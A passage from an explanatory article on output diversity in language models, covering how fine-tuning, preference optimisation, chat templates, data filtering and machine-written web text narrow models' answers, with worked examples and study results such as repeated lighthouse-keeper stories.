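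| Model | Quality, by a separate reward model | Variety of phrases | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored best on quality, phrase variety and the number of distinct answers, but it didn't improve embedding diversity. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the version with the reversed penalty clearly differs from the standard methods. Those methods barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little loss to prevent. The results may also be mixed because the bonus depends on the probability of the exact text. An unusual wording of the river metaphor therefore earns as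 large a bonus as an equally improbable new metaphor.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears among the model's current samples, which cancels the advantage of being common. In theory, each answer's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. On a simple grid with four equally good regions, a standard method converged on one region, while theirs found all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a larger grid the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy on a grid but much harder with metaphors.

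Other researchers change which answers the model learns from. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects good but rare answers as the preferred examples, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains one model to produce a different group of good answers for each numbered token in the prompt. None of these methods requires a broader pretraining corpus.

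### How fine-tuning teaches a single manner

None of this applies to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which accounted for most of the loss of diversity in Tulu 3's poems. SFT's likelihood objective doesn't favour the most common answer. The more likely cause is that the model switches from imitating the millions of writers in a pretraining corpus to imitating one helpful assistant who answers everybody.

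Suppose a corpus contains ten equally common kinds of writer, such as poets, physicists and sports reporters, and each kind always uses its own metaphor for time. The words "Time is" don't show which kind is writing, so a base model that fits the corpus perfectly and is given only those words will use each metaphor 10% of the time. The effective number of answers is 10. If the model is then fine-tuned on examples from just one kind of writer and fits them perfectly, it will always use the same metaphor. The effective number falls to 1, even though fine-tuning has added no preference beyond what is in the data.

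Real SFT data are more varied than that, but developers want a consistent style. Qiu and colleagues compared successive versions of two open assistants, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, to see how style develops. They looked at whether replies open with a stock phrase such as "Great question!" or close with an offer of further help, and at how replies use headings and lists. Many of the differences between the two assistants in these habits emerged during SFT.

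Preference optimisation then brought the content of their answers closer together. The embedding distance between the two assistants fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, and to 0.164 after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The answers also became more similar as measured by sentence-by-sentence matching and the two measures of shared wording, but the assistants' use of headings, openings and closings became less alike.

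These results fit the idea that SFT gives each assistant its own manner, and that preference optimisation then pushes different assistants towards similar content. But the sample is only two assistants, both from the Allen Institute for AI, so their training data and methods may be more alike than those of rival companies. Qiu and colleagues used the base models only as a rough reference, because those models needed to be shown example answers before they would respond properly.

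*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues, 2026) compared news writing by two generations of models with *New York Times* articles from two different years. The newer models, which had been through instruction tuning, used a narrower range of grammatical structures and especially of vocabulary than the older ones, which hadn't. The human articles changed little between the two years. This also suggests that instruction tuning makes outputs more alike, but the two generations differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

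### Short prompts and chat templates

An assistant's single manner of writing matters most when the prompt is short, because the model has to fill in whatever the user leaves out. "Write a metaphor about time" doesn't specify a reader, a mood or a purpose. Zhang and colleagues asked for stories that begin "Without a goodbye" and printed three typical results. In all three, a character called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. The examples are hand-picked, but they show how many choices a model can repeat from one story to the next. Elara is not the most common name in English fiction, so the model was probably not just choosing what appears most often in its training data.

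Even the format of a chat can trigger these defaults. Chat systems insert a user's words into a template, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The same tokens appeared throughout the model's fine-tuning, so it may have learned to associate them with the assistant's usual way of answering.

Yun and colleagues tested this by giving five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. The nine tasks included answering questions, finishing stories and inventing news items. The temperature was 1 and nucleus sampling used a p of 0.9. The plain request produced more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table shows the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt for two of the tasks:

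| Model | Questions, with template | Questions, plain | Stories, with template | Stories, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT only | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Removing the template roughly doubled the distance between stories for three of the five models. The parameters and sampling settings were the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the difference.

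The special tokens are only part of the cause. Yun and colleagues also replaced them with meaningless ones in the same layout, and then with just the words "user" and "assistant". Both versions increased variety a little, but giving the model the bare request increased it much more. With the full template, the model's probabilities were also more concentrated from the first few tokens. An answer that begins in the usual way is more likely to continue that way.

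In one demonstration, the researchers asked a model 1,024 times to "generate a random news". With the template, nearly all the headlines were about science. Without it, they were spread across topics such as sport, health and politics. Science probably doesn't dominate the news in any large corpus, so the skew towards it looks like another default that post-training introduced.

Removing the template doesn't turn an assistant back into its base model, and it can make the assistant's answers worse. Yun and colleagues found that models perform best on mathematics and on following detailed instructions when the format matches the one used in fine-tuning. Without the template, a model may also continue the text of the request instead of answering it. Some of the added variety could therefore come from worse answers, and embedding distance doesn't measure quality.

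### Counting only good answers

That weakness affects most comparisons between base models and assistants. A model that produces nonsense will get a high diversity score, so a fall in the score may partly reflect better answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured variety without giving credit for bad output. It compared Llama base models with assistants built on them, including the Tulu models.

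In one test, the researchers took 108 programming contest problems and removed the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input. Any program that did something with the input was acceptable. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers ran them all on the same test cases. A program counted as valid if it always returned a result without an error. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results on every test case, so no language model had to judge similarity. The other test used 100 story prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity.

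On measures that ignore quality, the preference-tuned models were much less varied than the base models, with an effect size of 2.3 for programs (based on embeddings) and 4.6 for stories (based on the judge's ratings). When only good output counted, the preference-tuned models were more varied than the base models, with effect sizes of 1.3 for programs and 1.5 for stories. By this measure, they were also more varied than models that had been through SFT alone.

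For programs, most of this advantage came from making fewer errors. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first writes 10 that work, all different, and the second writes 28 that work, of which 16 are different. The second model gives the user more usable ideas, so it is more varied if the measure counts different working programs per attempt, but it is less varied if the measure counts them per working program.

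The story result depends more heavily on the scoring. Shypula and colleagues multiply the difference between two stories by the quality of each, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Two stories with a quality of 0.4 each and a difference of 0.8 score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. If the quality doubles to 0.8, a difference of only 0.2 gives the same score. So one model could match another's score with stories that were much better but far more alike.

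Shypula and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat base models as the ideal, particularly for difficult tasks, which they often fail. The results don't contradict the evidence that post-training makes good answers more repetitive. Post-training should also help less with easy requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, because a base model that has seen a few examples can probably write an acceptable one most of the time. Post-training then has few bad answers to remove, so repetition among the good ones matters more.

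## What would a more diverse corpus change in principle?

Post-training can only narrow or reshape what a model learned in pretraining, so a developer might hope to get more varied answers by starting from a more diverse corpus. Whether this works depends on whether the added text covers new subjects or gives more varied answers to the same prompt. If a corpus gains thousands of new subjects but no new answers to a given prompt, a model trained on it may still compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

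### How a corpus can grow broader without gaining answers

A standard identity from information theory separates corpus breadth from conditional diversity:

H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

X is a prompt picked at random from the corpus, and Y is the text that answers it. H(Y) is the entropy of all the answers pooled together, or how hard it is to guess an answer without seeing the prompt. H(Y|X), the conditional diversity, is the entropy that remains once the prompt is known, averaged over prompts. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is how much knowing the prompt helps in guessing the answer, and it is large when different prompts have different answers. *Conditional Vendi Score* is based on the same identity, H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y).

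Suppose a small corpus contains ten equally common prompts, each with its own four answers in the proportions 60/20/10/10. The entropy-based measure gives about 3.0 effective answers per prompt and 30 in the whole corpus. A developer then adds 90 equally common prompts from patents and chess records, each with a single fixed answer. The effective number of answers in the whole corpus rises to about 111, but the average per prompt falls to 1.1. The original ten prompts still have the same answers in the same proportions. If the developer had instead evened out the four answers to each original prompt, the whole corpus would have had only 40 effective answers, but every prompt would have had 4.

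Some measures of data diversity capture only breadth. *Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee and colleagues, 2023) identifies which of GPT-2's parameters matter most for predicting each of several random batches of text. Its diversity coefficient is the average distance between the batches' parameter profiles. The coefficient was 0.158 for a collection of patents, 0.168 for medical abstracts and 0.195 for an equal mixture of the two. It doesn't compare different answers to the same prompt, so the mixture scores higher even if it contains no new way to describe time.

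Likelihood training fits a model to the text that follows each context. Patents and chess records rarely follow anything like a request for a metaphor, so training on them does little to change how the model answers one. Spanish metaphors mostly follow Spanish text, but they could still influence the English answers, because a model uses the same parameters for every language and may use an idea learned in one when writing in another. Whether this happens depends on how the model generalises, and a broader corpus alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

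Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) notes that text is naturally redundant, so each random addition to a corpus adds less diversity than the last. If 60% of existing writers chose a river, about 60% of a new random sample probably will too. A larger sample helps a model learn that proportion more accurately but doesn't reduce it.

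### Three corpora with the same four answers

To see what a change in the answers themselves would do, imagine three corpora in which people compare time to a river, a thief, a weaver or a candle, but in different proportions. Assume that the model learns the proportions perfectly. Post-training may then sharpen them, for instance because raters prefer familiar text. The table gives the effective number of answers, calculated from the collision probability:

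| Corpus (river / thief / weaver / candle) | Sampled as learned | Sharpening exponent 4 | Sharpening exponent 11 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 10 / 10 | 2.4 | 1.03 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 28 / 24 / 24 / 24 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1 |

For the second corpus, the collision probability is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, so the effective number is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Raising each probability to the power of 4 gives 0.0256, 0.0081, 0.0016 and 0.0001. Dividing these by their sum, 0.0354, gives shares of about 72%, 23%, 4.5% and 0.3%. The collision probability rises to 0.58, and the effective number falls to about 1.7.

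In this example, flatter data produce more varied answers at any finite exponent. The benefit can be larger after sharpening than before. Moving from the first corpus to the third raises the effective number by two thirds when the model samples from the distribution it learned, but more than triples it at an exponent of 4.

New data help little under strong sharpening if they leave one answer well ahead. River's share is a third lower in the second corpus than in the first, yet at an exponent of 11, river still makes up 96% of the model's answers. This is because sharpening raises the ratio between two answers' probabilities to the power of the exponent. An exponent of 4 raises the ratio of river to thief from 3 to 81 in the first corpus, from 1.3 to 3.2 in the second, and from 1.17 to 1.85 in the third.

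For the same reason, one corpus can have more effective answers than another but produce less variety after sharpening. A 40/20/20/20 split has 3.6 effective answers, while a 50/50 split has only 2. At an exponent of 4, the first falls to 1.4, but the second stays at 2 because its two answers are equally common. Adding rare answers is not enough to keep outputs varied if the most common answer remains much more common than each of the others.

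Reducing that lead can take a lot of data. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 metaphors for time, 600 of them about rivers. To reach the 28/24/24/24 split without deleting any, a developer would have to add about 1,140 more, none about rivers. The developer could instead remove most of the river metaphors or give them less weight in training, but either approach requires knowing which passages answer the same prompt and which answers are overrepresented. Doing this for every prompt someone might write would be much harder.

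None of this changes what greedy decoding does when the same model receives the same prompt again. It still picks the most probable option, whether the lead is 28 to 24 or 60 to 20. For exact ties, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines the zero-temperature limit as an even choice among the tied answers, but a typical greedy decoder would break the tie the same way each time.

Flatter data could still make different models less alike under greedy decoding. Suppose each model learns from its own random sample of 100 metaphors. With the 60/20/10/10 corpus, a river would be the most common metaphor in almost every sample, so nearly all the models would output it. With the 28/24/24/24 corpus, a river would be the most common in only about half of the samples. About a third of pairs of models would then output the same metaphor, although each model would still produce the same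 one on every run. The benefit would be smaller for models that share training data.

### How breadth lets a prompt bring out variety

A broader corpus can also help without changing the default answer at all. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe a model's prediction as a weighted average over possible sources of the text, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. For an answer y to a prompt x, this is

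p(y|x) = Σₛ p(s|x) p(y|x,s)

Here p(y|x,s) is how often source s would give answer y to prompt x, and p(s|x) is how strongly the prompt suggests that source. Whoever writes the prompt controls the second factor. For example, a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the prediction towards what Reddit users would write.

Suppose the original corpus has the 60/20/10/10 split, and a developer adds a collection of poetry in which the split is 10/20/30/40. The effect depends on how much weight the prompt gives to poetry:

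| Weight on poetry | River / thief / weaver / candle | Sampled as learned | Sharpening exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.5 / 20 / 10.2 / 10.3 | 2.4 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 50 / 20 / 14 / 16 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the prompt reads like an ordinary request, the poetry makes almost no difference, but if it clearly asks for a poem, the candle becomes the most common answer, and even greedy decoding gives it. At an exponent of 4, someone who split their prompts evenly between the two kinds would get about 2.6 effective answers overall, compared with 1.03 from ordinary requests alone.

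A source that makes up little of the corpus, and barely affects the default answer, can still determine the answer to a well-chosen prompt, provided that the model had enough examples to learn from. For example, poetry might be only 5% of the text, but a prompt might contain words that are each three times as likely in poetry as elsewhere. If each word counts as independent evidence, three of them raise the weight on poetry to 59%, and five raise it to 93%.

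In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) show how a model could learn to do this. In their simplified account, each training document follows a hidden pattern, such as the usual order of facts in a biography, and the model must infer that pattern to predict the text. The same skill lets it infer what the examples in a prompt have in common. They prove that the model's most likely answer becomes the right one as the prompt includes more examples, if the examples distinguish the intended pattern clearly enough from the others. When they trained small models on artificial text, the ability depended on the training documents having such patterns. A broad corpus is therefore most useful for steering when the model can tell the different kinds of text apart.

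One way to make that easier is to label the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web address before it during the first 90% of training. They could then steer a model with 1.6 billion parameters by adding an address to the prompt. The model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test with a trivia site's address, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Across a broader set of tests, adding suitable addresses raised this model's average score by 0.5 points but an ordinary model's by only 0.1. The results show that a prompt can select among sources, but the tests measured accuracy, so they don't show how much variety this adds.

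### Does steering work on real assistants?

The clearest evidence about variety involves languages. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, asked four assistants to name people in professions such as writing or singing. When prompted in English, the assistants named mostly Americans. The researchers then asked the same questions in English, Chinese and Japanese, each time telling the model that it was an assistant who spoke that language, and combined the answers. They also tested the models on controversial statements about social norms, offering two reasons to agree and two to disagree as answers.

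The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The scores are entropies, scaled from 0 (no variety) to 1 (the maximum possible). Every method combines three answers, and the first row uses three differently worded English prompts.

| Method | Reasons chosen | Agree or disagree | Background of people named |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.079 | 0.076 | 0.315 |
| Random personas, in English | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.335 |
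| Three language backgrounds, all in English | 0.191 | 0.172 | 0.360 |
| Three language backgrounds, each in its own language | 0.249 | 0.210 | 0.415 |

A model can learn about singers from many countries and still name mostly Americans when someone asks in English. Adding languages to its corpus gives it more answers to draw on, but the prompt has to elicit them. In early tests, changing the prompt's language increased variety only if the prompt also described the assistant as a speaker of that language.

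The prompt's language also affected how many of the names were correct. Wang and colleagues had people check 105 of the Chinese names from each method on Google and Wikipedia. When the prompt was in Chinese, 92 of the names belonged to someone in the right profession, compared with 77 when the prompt was in English but described a Chinese-speaking assistant. Some of the apparent variety therefore came from names that the model had made up or matched with the wrong job.

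Combining answers to different prompts mainly uses the I(X;Y) term in the identity above, the differences between prompts. It doesn't show that H(Y|X) has increased, and someone who keeps asking the same question in English will still get mostly Americans. All four models were assistants, so post-training may have caused part of the American default.

To make outputs more varied, a prompt has to change the kind of text the model predicts, and rewording doesn't always do that. When Jiang and colleagues paraphrased 30 open-ended requests and gave them to 42 models, the answers stayed fairly similar. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) found that, when models wrote shopping queries, instructions about sentence structure increased the variety of wording more than a description of the shopper's demographics did. But the effect depended on the model. Queries from Gemini 3.1 and Opus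 4.6 became much more varied, while those from Qwen3 became more repetitive.

Post-training may also make models harder to steer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks that required adjusting to new information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's opinions from their earlier answers. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, so the models had not generally lost the ability to use examples. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models tendencies so strong that examples can't easily override them. If so, an assistant trained on a broad corpus might make poor use of it even when the prompt indicates which part is relevant.

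### What would "maximally diverse" data be?

If diversity is taken literally, the most diverse text is random noise. Miranda and colleagues set the top of their scale with text in which every token is equally likely at every position. This text scored 0.404, while the Pile, a large public corpus drawn from many sources, scored 0.246. A model trained on random text could only learn to produce more of it, because the earlier tokens contain no information about the next one. Shypula and colleagues make the same point about models' output.

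A more sensible goal is to make all good answers to a prompt equally common, but this depends on which answers count as different, and the data can't show which way of counting is right. If the good answers are a river, a thief, a weaver and a candle, each gets 25%. If a stream counts as a fifth answer, each gets 20%, and the total for running water rises from 25% to 40%.

Equal shares can also misrepresent how people use language. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people often give the same answer when asked to complete "as busy as a". If a corpus completed the phrase with "bee" no more often than with any of 19 other animals, a model trained on it would give more varied but less idiomatic answers.

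Developers could instead give every source equal weight, so that large websites don't outweigh small ones. This would make both rare viewpoints and rare mistakes more common. Suppose 95% of a corpus comes from a source that answers a factual question correctly 95% of the time, and the rest comes from one that is right 60% of the time. A model that learns the overall proportions will be right about 93% of the time. With equal weights, it will be right about 78% of the time. Its answers will be more varied, but much of the added variety will come from wrong answers.

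Sharpening can remove such errors, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed with chess. They trained a small model on games between players rated no higher than 1000. At a temperature close to zero, the model played at a rating of about 1500. Weak players make different blunders, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's choice. The model chose the move a chess engine ranked best 29.6% of the time at the near-zero temperature, against 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

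Suppose three players each find the best move half of the time and otherwise make a blunder that neither of the others makes. Across all their moves, the best move appears 50% of the time and each blunder about 17%. Raising these shares to the fourth power and rescaling them to total 100% gives the best move 96%. The same calculation applied to metaphors would remove good alternatives as readily as bad ones.

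This kind of improvement needs varied data. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest this was because the players' moves were too similar. So if an assistant's output is strongly sharpened, more diverse data could improve the answer it usually gives without making it give that answer less often.

A developer who wants diverse data therefore has to decide what kind of diversity the model's answers should have. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish between covering the valid answers and matching a target distribution, which specifies how often each answer should appear. Someone looking for a product name mainly needs coverage, because a good name is useful however rarely people think of it. Someone simulating a survey needs each opinion to appear as often as it does in the population, so they also have to choose the population.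 For book reviews, the obvious target is the range of opinions among actual readers, whereas Wu and colleagues got uniform praise from models.

A corpus can't lead a model to give both an even spread of answers to a prompt and the proportions found among real people, unless those proportions are already even. Keeping the natural proportions preserves information about how common each answer is, while evening them out makes rare answers easier to get by default. Users can also say in the prompt which they want, but this helps only if they think to ask and the model can still respond to the request.

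## Does broader pretraining data make outputs more varied?

A direct test would involve training models from scratch on corpora of equal size but different breadth, then sampling many answers from each model to the same prompts. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment at scale. Some experiments vary the breadth of the corpus but measure something other than the variety of outputs, so most of the evidence comes from comparing what models write with their training data.

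Miranda and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters on patents, medical abstracts, or an equal mixture of the two, using the same number of tokens within each comparison. They then tested how well the models predicted general web text. In all 15 runs they plotted, the average prediction loss fell as the training data became more diverse.

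A lower penalty means that a model's probabilities are closer to the real ones, which can make its output more or less varied. If the data have the 60/30/10 split between a river, a thief and a weaver, a model that began by producing all three equally often would become less varied as it improved, while one that began by producing the river almost every time would become more varied.

The runs were also small. None used more than 2.2 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion. *Facts in Stats* (2025) isolated diversity more strictly by retraining models on datasets that differed in nothing else, but it measured how well the models generalised to unfamiliar data.

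### Variety at different points in pretraining

OLMo's developers released versions of the model from throughout its pretraining, so researchers can measure how variety changes as a model learns from more text. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) had these versions continue story prompts from Reddit. Vocabulary variety started very high, because an untrained model produces random tokens. It fell sharply over the first 2 billion tokens of training, then rose for the rest. The variety of sentence structures also fell early but soon levelled off. The variety of meanings rose at first, then levelled off.

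A comparison of finished models gave a similar result. Falcon and OLMo, trained on 1.5 and 2.7 trillion tokens, used a narrower vocabulary than Llama 3.1, but their outputs were no less varied in sentence structure or meaning. Guo and colleagues conclude that more data generally widens vocabulary, but that increasing variety in structure and meaning requires a different approach.

This is weak evidence about breadth, since the later versions of OLMo were trained on more of the same corpus rather than a broader one. The researchers also took only one story per prompt, so their scores don't measure conditional diversity.

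### Book reviews compared with their likely source

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) looked at repeated answers to the same prompt. They chose 742 books from the review site Goodreads, took ten human reviews of each, and asked models to write ten more for each. A classifier then labelled each review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books with an average score above 0.95, which means all ten reviews were positive.

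| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, built on Llama 2 with SFT | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, built on Llama 2 with RLHF | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The three Llama models share a pretraining corpus, so the corpus can't explain why the assistants are so much more positive than the base model. The base model was already slightly more positive than the readers, which fits Wu and Farnia's finding that base models are somewhat narrower than their training text. But the base model preserved most of the disagreement between reviewers, and the assistants built on it lost that disagreement.

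Llama 2's training data probably includes Goodreads, but Meta hasn't published the full list of sources. The researchers also discarded generated reviews that another model predicted very poorly. This removed gibberish but may also have removed some unusual opinions.

Computer programs showed a similar narrowing. For 100 easy contest problems, a plagiarism checker detected no overlap between correct solutions written by people, but a great deal between correct solutions by the same model. The open models couldn't solve the problems, so the test covered only assistants and doesn't show which stage of training caused the narrowing.

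### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace one repeated story back to the training data. They gave four models five nearly identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Three of the models were small commercial ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the fourth was a version of OLMo 3, whose training data are public.

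Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the 11 words in 2,700 recent English novels and in OLMo 3's training data. These are the rates per million words for six of them:

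| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

The models' output does not follow corpus frequency. "Mayor" is ten times as common as "Elias" in novels, but the models write "Elias" twelve times as often as "mayor". Even in OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, or just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words, so a model that reproduced those proportions would use them in about 4 of every 100 stories.

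This is strong evidence against the idea that models simply repeat whatever is most common in their data. It also suggests that broadening the pretraining corpus would change little, because OLMo 3's corpus already contains a huge amount of fiction in which Elias hardly appears.

However, a kind of story can be rare and still be more common than any other. Suppose that lighthouse stories make up 4% of the data and 960 other kinds make up 0.1% each. Lighthouse stories are 40 times as common as any other kind, and a sharpening exponent of 2 would raise their share to more than 60%. The overall share is also a poor guide to how often lighthouse stories follow a request as bare as "Write a story" in the data. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and people usually name the characters when they ask for those. Hamilton and Mimno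 don't report how often the lighthouse appears in answers to bare requests, the share that likelihood training would reproduce.

The timing points to preference optimisation. The 11 words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of the preferred stories used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but haven't tested, that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves generic tales like this one as the safe choice.

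Deleting the 3,053 stories might not solve the problem either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied 20 models and found that banning the overused names in the prompt led the models to overuse new ones. The bans also more than halved the share of names that real people have. Banning names in a prompt differs from changing the training data, but the result suggests that the models' concentration on a few names doesn't depend on Elias in particular.

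### Repetition that is already in base models

Post-training may not create all of this repetition. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three base models to complete metaphors. With a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), the answers were varied, and time could be a rubber band or a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, the base models became much more repetitive. The table shows the most common comparison in 100 answers:

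| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn to converge in pretraining and that post-training reveals and amplifies this tendency. They suggest that the training objective itself may cause it. A simpler possibility is that the models are matching their data, as likelihood training rewards them for doing. On today's web, text that begins with "Sure! Happy to help." probably comes mostly from chat assistants, so a base model that continues it with a metaphor common in assistants' replies may be predicting that kind of text correctly.

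In a preliminary analysis, they also found that they couldn't predict which comparison a model would favour from its frequency in the pretraining corpus alone. That agrees with the lighthouse case, although they didn't study the corpora in detail and tested only five topics. If part of the repetition does come from pretraining, it matters what developers remove from their corpora and how much of the remaining text is machine-written.

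### What filtering removes

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that in the making of DCLM-Baseline, a widely used public corpus, simple cleaning rules kept 13% of the original text and the complete process kept 2.1%. Part of the loss is harmless or even helpful to variety, because the process also deletes duplicates.

Many filters for pretraining data treat Wikipedia, books and newswire as the standard for good text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that this amounts to a judgement about whose language belongs in the corpus. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is often underrepresented in open pretraining corpora. One cause is that the list of blocked words used to build the C4 corpus disproportionately removes this language.

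Filtering narrows the answers to a prompt only if it removes some answers more often than others. Suppose a corpus has the 60/30/10 split between a river, a thief and a weaver. A filter that keeps 2% of every kind of text leaves the split unchanged. A filter that keeps 3% of the river passages, perhaps because they sound more like an encyclopedia, and 1% of the others changes it to about 82/14/5. The effective number of answers falls from 2.2 to 1.4. A filter that penalized clichés would have the opposite effect. Most filters score each document separately, so they cannot account for how many other documents give the same answer.

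A little evidence links stricter filtering to less variety. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5 wrote more varied stories than Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo by every measure. Its stories covered 75% of the range of sentence structures found in human stories, while the other three models each covered between 35% and 39%. The researchers note that Qwen's developers filtered only for quality, while the others also filtered extensively for privacy and safety. But these were finished assistants that differed in many other ways, including their post-training.

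Developers filter training data because this usually improves models on the tasks they care about. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models learned more from several passes over a small, carefully filtered corpus than from one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. Diversity can also improve performance. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the best results came from combining quality-filtered web pages with code selected for diversity, probably because the quality filter had left too little code. Neither study measured how varied the models' answers were, so a developer who relied on such results could make outputs less varied without noticing.

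### Machine-written text in the corpus

The web that developers filter increasingly contains the output of earlier models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the web archive that most corpora draw on. They estimate that by August 2026, 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, up from almost none before 2022. The share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It ranged from 11.6% on the sites with the most important incoming links to 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs.

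A developer might otherwise look to those small sites for unusual voices. A bigger crawl may therefore add pages by more authors, but also more text in the style of a few assistants.

Some developers also add machine-written text deliberately, often by having a model rewrite web pages. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found fewer distinct pairs of adjacent words in such text than in the original pages, even in samples of equal length. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that vocabulary grows much faster in human text than in machine-written text, whichever model wrote it. But some models write more varied text than others. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), 7,619 of 10,000 mathematics texts by a small Qwen model began with the same label, while texts by SmolLM2, a model of similar size, had 1,897 different openings. The SmolLM2 texts were less reliable,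 with only 68% containing a complete solution, but models trained on them performed better.

A model's prediction depends on which kind of text the prompt resembles, so text written by assistants can affect a model's answers out of proportion to its share of the corpus. Suppose that 40% of human writers compare time to a river and that assistants do so 85% of the time. If assistants wrote 24% of the metaphors for time in a corpus, the river's overall share would rise only from 40% to 51%. But if nearly all the text that looks like a polite answer to a request came from assistants, the river's share after such a request would be close to 85%, however many human writers the rest of the corpus contained.

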